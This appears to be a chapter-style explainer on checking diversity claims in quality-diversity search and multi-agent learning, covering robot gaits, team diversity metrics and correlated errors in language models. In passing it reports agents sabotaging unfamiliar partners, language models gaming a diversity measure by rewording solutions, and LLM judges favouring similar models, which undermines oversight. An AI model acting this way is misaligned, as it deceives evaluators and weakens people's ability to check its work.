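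Training seeds matter because the agents in an archive are not independent. Most descend from a few ancestors, so an archive of 1,000 agents counts as one observation of the method that produced it. For this reason, Flageat and Cully (2023) repeated every setup ten times.

A held-out measure helps only if it differs from the training measure in a way that could reveal the error being checked for. The fresh random functions in *AutoQD* show only that a result did not depend on one random draw. A second judge, like the one that found fewer approaches in the mathematics experiments, is a stronger test.

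One can check a diversity score against people's judgements by showing them pairs of recordings and asking whether the two agents behave the same way. Some pairs should be two recordings of the same agent, since otherwise someone who always answers "different" would appear to confirm the score. Experimenters should also report how much the judges agree with one another. But Zhao and colleagues warn that low agreement isn't always a fault, and that a majority vote can erase a minority's point of view. If one judge attends to a robot's rhythm and another to its posture, both may be right, and the experimenter has to decide which difference the claim is about.

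Testing agents in a changed environment checks their robustness as well as their reproducibility. Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues distinguish reproducibility, which is consistent behaviour in the training environment, from robustness, which is good performance when the environment changes, for example when the floor is more slippery. A set of gaits can be diverse on the original floor even if every robot falls over on a slippery one. That failure counts against a claim of diversity only if the claim was that the gaits would also work in other environments.

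### Passing one check and failing another

The checks rule out different things, so their results often conflict. The Hanabi agents that sabotaged unfamiliar partners would have passed re-evaluation, because they did it consistently, but they failed with new partners. Language models that learned to reword the same solutions would also pass re-evaluation and do better than clones, but a judge comparing their approaches would find little variety. Every human viewer might judge forty slow, clumsy gaits to be different even if the gaits were no more varied than random policies.

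When measures conflict, the diversity may still be real. *QD-Rec* (2026) describes a system that builds an archive of recommendations, using a language model to decide whether each new entry differs enough from the most similar existing ones. The archive kept growing throughout the run, but the average distance between entries hardly changed after about 100 evaluations. The paper attributes this to later entries being new ideas within the range the archive already spanned. This is plausible, since adding entries between existing ones need not raise the average distance. But the same pattern would appear if the language model had been accepting rewordings of existing entries. Having people compare late entries with the ones most similar to them would help to decide between the two explanations.

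### A protocol for published claims

The following steps start with the checks that take the least work. A reader who has only the paper can do the first two and look for evidence that the others were done.

1. **State the claim.** Write down which agents are supposed to differ, in what respect and for what purpose. Check that the measure covers that respect.
2. **Compare noise with resolution.** Find out how many runs each agent's values are based on, and whether the noise is small compared with a cell or with the typical distance between agents.
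3. **Re-evaluate.** Run the final agents again, move them to their corrected positions and recalculate the score. Do the same for every method in the comparison.
4. **Add controls.** Calculate the score for clones and for random agents under the same procedure.
5. **Repeat the training** with several seeds.
6. **Use a second kind of evidence**, such as a held-out measure or people's judgements, chosen to fit the claim from step 1.
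7. **Change the environment or the partners**, if the claim extends to new ones.

Suppose a paper reports a new algorithm for the two-footed runner. The measures are again foot contact, on a ten-by-ten grid. The paper reports that the algorithm found "82 distinct gaits", 37% more than the 60 that MAP-Elites found. Both figures come from one training run, with a single evaluation per policy. All these numbers are invented.

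Step 1 already weakens the claim. A gait also includes step length and rhythm, so 82 filled cells can at most show 82 combinations of foot contact. In step 2, someone runs a few of the policies repeatedly and finds that foot contact typically varies by eight percentage points, nearly the width of a cell. Many of the 82 policies are therefore likely to be in the wrong place. Re-evaluation confirms this and reverses the comparison:

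| | New algorithm | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled, as published | 82 | 60 |
| Cells filled, corrected | 34 | 45 |
| QD-score, as published | 410 | 252 |
| QD-score, corrected | 136 | 180 |
| QD-score loss | 67% | 29% |

The controls do show, however, that the new algorithm has found some real variety. After correction, copies of one policy fill two cells. Random policies fill 12, and none of these policies runs further than a metre. In four more training runs of each algorithm, the new one fills between 29 and 43 cells after correction, and MAP-Elites fills between 35 and 48. The ranges overlap, so it would be premature to say that MAP-Elites is better.

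For step 6, viewers watch pairs of clips and judge whether both show the same policy, which is true of half the pairs. When the policies come from neighbouring cells, the viewers are right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. When the policies are at least three cells apart, they are right 90% of the time. There are clearly several recognisable gaits, but fewer than 34. The paper makes no claim about other surfaces, so step 7 isn't needed to assess it, but anyone who wants to use the gaits on carpet would need to carry out that step.

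A defensible version of the claim is that, on the floor used in training, the new algorithm finds about 34 repeatable combinations of foot contact, and that people can tell apart the ones that differ most. The evidence doesn't support the claim that it finds more combinations than MAP-Elites does.

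## Does a higher diversity score predict better performance?

A diversity score can be both high and accurate for a set of gaits that all fail on a slippery floor. Whether diversity improves performance is therefore a separate question from whether the score measures it accurately.

The simplest evidence is a positive correlation between diversity and performance, but populations usually differ in other ways too. The simulated customers who found the most problems with a meal-delivery plan were more varied than the others, but they were also written by a different program. The correlation can also be negative. Rewarding correct answers made language models better at mathematics while reducing the number of approaches they used. Experiments that change only how diverse the agents are give stronger evidence but are much rarer.

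### A robot that loses a leg

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used a diverse archive of gaits to help a six-legged robot recover from damage. Each gait has 36 parameters. The measures are the share of time that each of the six legs touches the ground, rounded to one of five values, which makes $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells. Over two weeks, MAP-Elites tried 40 million gaits on a simulated, undamaged robot and filled about 13,000 cells.

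The archive provides a predicted speed for each gait. When the real robot slows down, it doesn't diagnose the damage but searches the archive:

1. Try the gait with the highest predicted speed, with a small bonus for uncertain predictions.
2. Measure the actual speed.
3. Correct the predictions for gaits with similar foot contact.
4. Repeat until the best gait tried so far reaches 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

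After a single test of gait $g$, the new prediction for gait $x$ is approximately

$$\mu(x) = P(x) + k(x,g)\,\bigl[v(g) - P(g)\bigr] ,$$

where $P$ is the speed predicted by the archive, $v(g)$ is the measured speed, and $k$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. Suppose the archive predicted 0.35 metres per second for the tested gait but the robot managed only 0.10. A gait with a similarity of 0.5 and a prediction of 0.30 then drops to 0.175. One bad test can therefore count against a whole family of gaits, such as those that rely on a missing leg.

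Cully and colleagues ran 40 tests on the real robot in each of six conditions. The table compares the median speed after adapting with the speed of a standard hand-designed gait, in metres per second:

| Condition | Standard gait | After adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
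| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot typically needed eight trials, which took about 66 seconds. Undamaged, it needed three.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Cully and colleagues removed or replaced them in simulation. The simulated robot had lost one leg, and each variant had 480 runs:

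| Method | Speed after 17 trials | Speed after 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Archive, gaits tried at random | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Archive, same search without the predicted speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Archive, gradient search | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| No archive, same search over the 36 parameters | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| No archive, gradient search over the 36 parameters | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Trying 17 randomly chosen gaits from the archive worked better than 150 trials of either method that didn't use the archive. This is controlled evidence that the archive helps, but its gaits are both varied and fast, and it lets the robot search six numbers instead of 36. No variant used an archive with equally fast but less varied gaits, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from diversity.

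Coverage alone would be a poor measure of an archive's value. In a separate comparison, after 20 million evaluations, random sampling had filled 55% of the archive's cells and MAP-Elites had filled 83%. The relative difference in average speed was much larger, with 0.06 metres per second for random sampling and 0.22 for MAP-Elites.

Cully and colleagues also built archives with ten other sets of measures, such as the tilt of the body or the energy used by each leg. After 17 trials, the damaged robot's median speed was between 0.204 and 0.241 with these sets, and 0.241 with foot contact. Even six measures drawn at random from 63 candidates gave 0.232. All the candidates described how the robot walked, so an archive built on any six of them still contained different gaits. The choice of measures mattered far less here than in the mazes, perhaps because walking has fewer dead ends. But the experiment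 varied the kind of measure and not the level of diversity, so it can't show whether a higher score would have predicted a better recovery.

The same method failed more often on a robot arm with eight joints, which had to drop a ball into a bin. Cully and colleagues damaged the joints in 14 ways. In 12 cases, the arm reached the bin in every run, but in the other two it succeeded only 60% and 80% of the time. The archive had more than 11,000 postures, but none that could compensate for the damage in those two cases. Cully and colleagues mainly blame the measure, the gripper's final position. The archive kept only one posture for each position, even if the arm could have reached it in several ways.

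### Resilience that rewards do not reveal

For teams, some of the evidence comes from experiments with System Neural Diversity (SND), the mean distance between the agents' actions. In the paper that introduced it, Bettini and colleagues simulated two robots that had to travel north together, one metre apart. One of them could shield the other from the wind by moving in front. In one version the robots shared a network, and in the other each had its own. Bettini and colleagues then turned the wind on and off during training:

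| Training iterations | Wind | Robots with separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | no | behave almost identically |
| 100–400 | yes | learn to shield, and SND rises |
| 400–600 | no | keep the formation, and SND stays above its first level |
| from 600 | yes | earn the maximum reward immediately |

The robots with a shared network never learned to shield. Both versions earned the same reward in the second calm period, so only the SND showed that one had kept a useful skill. Bettini and colleagues call this latent resilience.

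The experiment controlled the wind but not the diversity. The robots with a shared network couldn't observe which of them had the shielding shape, so they couldn't take different roles. The experiment also didn't test whether runs with a higher SND coped better. When the wind returned, the robots with separate networks needed less diversity than the first time. A later experiment, with two linked robots and a gap that narrowed during training, showed the same pattern, but it also compared separate networks with a shared one.

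In another task, two identical robots carried a rod with an off-centre weight through a gap. The robots earned the maximum reward in training whether they shared a network or had separate ones, but those with separate networks performed better when Bettini and colleagues added noise to the sensors. SND was also higher with separate networks, but this may not have caused the better performance. The shared network had to infer each robot's role from its sensor readings, and the noise probably made this harder.

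In the same paper, SND and reward don't always move together. Four robots earned the same reward whether they had separate goals or shared one, although SND fell almost to zero when they shared a goal. In a task with two robots of different sizes, SND fell during training as the reward rose. The robots needed to behave differently only while choosing which gap each would take.

### Setting the score during training

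In *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bettini and colleagues introduce Diversity Control (DiCo), which fixes the SND during training. An experimenter can therefore train the same team at several levels of diversity and compare the results. Each agent's policy is the sum of a part that all agents share, $\pi_h$, and a deviation of its own, $\pi_{h,i}$:

$$\pi_i(o) = \pi_h(o) + \frac{\text{SND}_{\text{target}}}{\text{SND}_{\text{current}}}\, \pi_{h,i}(o) ,$$

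where $o$ is an observation and $\text{SND}_{\text{current}}$ is the diversity of the deviations before scaling. Suppose that the shared part of two agents' steering is 0.1 and that their deviations are 0.1 and −0.1. The deviations are 0.2 apart. With a target of 0.6, DiCo multiplies them by three, so the agents steer by 0.4 and −0.2, which are 0.6 apart.

DiCo fixes only the average behavioural distance between agents, so they can learn where to differ. When two agents had to reach different goals, their behaviour differed most in the area between the goals, where they had to move in opposite directions, and differed little where both goals were in the same direction.

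If actions have limits, agents could satisfy the constraint without acting differently. Suppose the strongest possible push is 1 and two agents output 2 and 5. Their outputs are 3 apart, but both agents push with a force of 1. Bettini and colleagues add a penalty for outputs beyond the limits, so the training objective does change slightly in such tasks.

Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, then used DiCo on simulated football. The table combines their two-a-side result with results from the DiCo and SND papers:

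| Task | Effect of the diversity target |
|---|---|
| Four agents collect four pieces of food | a high target (6) gave faster learning than no constraint |
| Two agents chase a third | 0.6 earned almost twice as much as 0.3 |
| Four rowers turn a boat | 1.33 was best, and both 0.5 and 2 were worse |
| Two-a-side football without kicking | 0.2 was best, and both 0.1 and 0.5 were worse |
| Four agents push a box from inside | 0 and 0.1 gave the fastest learning, and 1.2 was worse |
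| Two agents go to the same goal | 0 was best, and reward fell as the target rose |

In the chasing task, chasers without a diversity constraint settled at an SND of about 0.3, and both ran straight at their target. A team fixed at 0.3 did equally well, so the constraint alone made no difference. With SND fixed at 0.6, one chaser learned to cut off the escape route while the other pursued.

For the boat, one can calculate the best SND in advance. Each rower applies a force between −1 and 1, and the two on one side have to push in the opposite direction from the two on the other. At full force, four of the six pairs are 2 apart and the other two pairs are identical, so the SND is $(4 \times 2)/6 = 1.33$. This is also the highest possible mean distance between four forces in that range, so the forces alone cannot meet a target of 2.

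In other tasks, the best level of diversity is hard to predict. When the two-a-side footballers could also kick, the best target rose from 0.2 to 0.75, partly because kicking gave them more ways to differ in their actions. In five-a-side football with kicking, teams with unconstrained diversity became extremely diverse and failed to learn the game, while teams with controlled diversity did best. These comparisons vary the SND directly, so they are better evidence than the wind experiment, but most use only three to five training runs per setting.

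Bettini and colleagues also had a diverse five-a-side team, with a diversity target of 0.2, play 10,000 matches against a team of identical agents. Both teams had scored in nearly every match against their training opponents. The diverse team won 50.6% of the matches, and the identical agents won less than 49.4%, because matches without a goal were draws. But only the best team of each kind played, so even 10,000 matches don't show how often another diverse team would win.

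### Which tasks reward specialisation?

Each piece of food needs only one agent, whereas every push on the box adds to the others. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, turn this kind of difference into a condition on the reward function. They consider $N$ agents that each divide one unit of effort among $M$ tasks. If $a_j$ lists the efforts that all the agents put into task $j$, the team's reward is

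$$R = U\bigl(T(a_1), \dots, T(a_M)\bigr) ,$$

where $T$ turns the efforts on one task into a score and $U$ combines the scores. The heterogeneity gain is the best reward for agents that can divide their effort differently, minus the best reward for agents that must all divide it in the same way.

The condition mainly concerns $T$. If dividing the same total effort more unequally among agents always raises a task's score, $T$ is strictly Schur-convex. The gain is then positive as long as $U$ rises with every task's score, unless identical agents do best by all working on a single task. If a more unequal division never raises the score, $T$ is Schur-concave and the gain is zero.

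For example, suppose two robots divide their effort between two goals. Highest, lowest and average don't all meet the strict conditions of the theorem, so Amir and colleagues derive their gains separately:

| Score for one goal | Team reward | Best identical robots | Best robots free to differ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highest effort | lowest score | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| highest effort | highest score | 1 | 1 | 0 |
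| average effort | lowest score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| lowest effort | lowest score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first row, one robot is enough for each goal but both goals matter, so the robots should split up. Identical robots can only give each goal half their effort. In the second row, a single goal is enough, so both robots can go to the same one. In the last row, a goal needs both robots, so splitting up would earn nothing.

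The gain depends on the agents' abilities too. If a robot can't divide its effort, the third row also has a gain of 0.5. Identical robots then have to choose the same goal, which leaves the other with a score of zero, whereas robots that split up give each goal an average effort of 0.5.

Amir and colleagues tested the predictions by training teams with separate networks and teams with a shared one. In a simple game with four agents and four tasks, the gains from separate networks matched the theory. When simulated robots had to move to their goals, the gains changed in size, but the theory still correctly predicted which rewards would favour separate networks. In another experiment, an algorithm adjusted the reward function to make separate networks as advantageous as possible. It arrived at the kind of reward the theory predicts would favour them, in which inequality within a task raises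 that task's score and balance between tasks raises the total.

The theory is about how agents behave, not whether they share a network. As Amir and colleagues let agents with a shared network sense one another better, the agents learned to take different roles and the advantage of separate networks disappeared. The theory also compares only the best possible teams, so a designer can use it to judge whether a task rewards any diversity at all, but not whether raising the SND from 0.2 to 0.5 would help.

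### Different wording, same mistakes

When language models vote on an answer, shared mistakes affect the result, but differences in wording don't. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, even if their explanations differ. If no two ever fail on the same question, the majority is always right.

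Simply counting how often two models agree is misleading, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this. For questions with $k$ options, two models with accuracies $p$ and $q$ and independent mistakes would be expected to give the same answer on a share

$$E = pq + \frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{k-1}$$

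of the questions. If they actually agree on a share $A$, their similarity is

$$\kappa = \frac{A - E}{1 - E} .$$

This score is 0 when the models' mistakes are independent and 1 when the models always agree. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give each option instead of only their final answers.

Here are two invented pairs of models answering questions with five options:

| Accuracy of both models | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Similarity |
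|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 65.0% | 0.43 |
| 95% | 91% | 90.3% | 0.07 |

The second pair agrees more often, but its mistakes are almost independent. A score based on raw agreement would rank the pairs the wrong way round for someone who wants models to catch each other's errors.

Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. They also found that a strong model gained more from training on a weaker model's answers when the two made different mistakes. More capable models made more similar mistakes, which agrees with the trading experiment by Ross and colleagues. These are correlations across existing models, which also differ in size, training data and developer. Shared mistakes are a plausible cause, but nobody had changed the similarity of two models while keeping everything else fixed.

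For forecasts, the benefit of diversity follows from an exact identity. If forecasters give values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with average $\bar{x}$, and the true value is $y$, then

$$(\bar{x} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 .$$

The squared error of a group's average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose a shop will sell 100 coats. If two models both predict 110, their average is off by 10. If one predicts 110 and the other 90, each is still off by 10, but their average is correct.

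More spread doesn't help if it makes the individual forecasts worse by the same amount. Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. Forecasts of 40% and 100% have nine times the spread (0.09 against 0.01), but they also average 70%, so the squared error of the average is still 0.09. The spread increased by 0.08, but so did the average squared error of the individual forecasts, from 0.10 to 0.18.

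A fair test of whether behaviourally different models make a better crowd has to compare crowds whose members are equally accurate. It should also include a crowd of the same size made by sampling one model repeatedly, since averaging can remove some random error even without different models. Behavioural differences can improve the average only if they lead to different forecasts. Two models may give quite different reasons for the same forecast of 70%, and the average is then still 70%.
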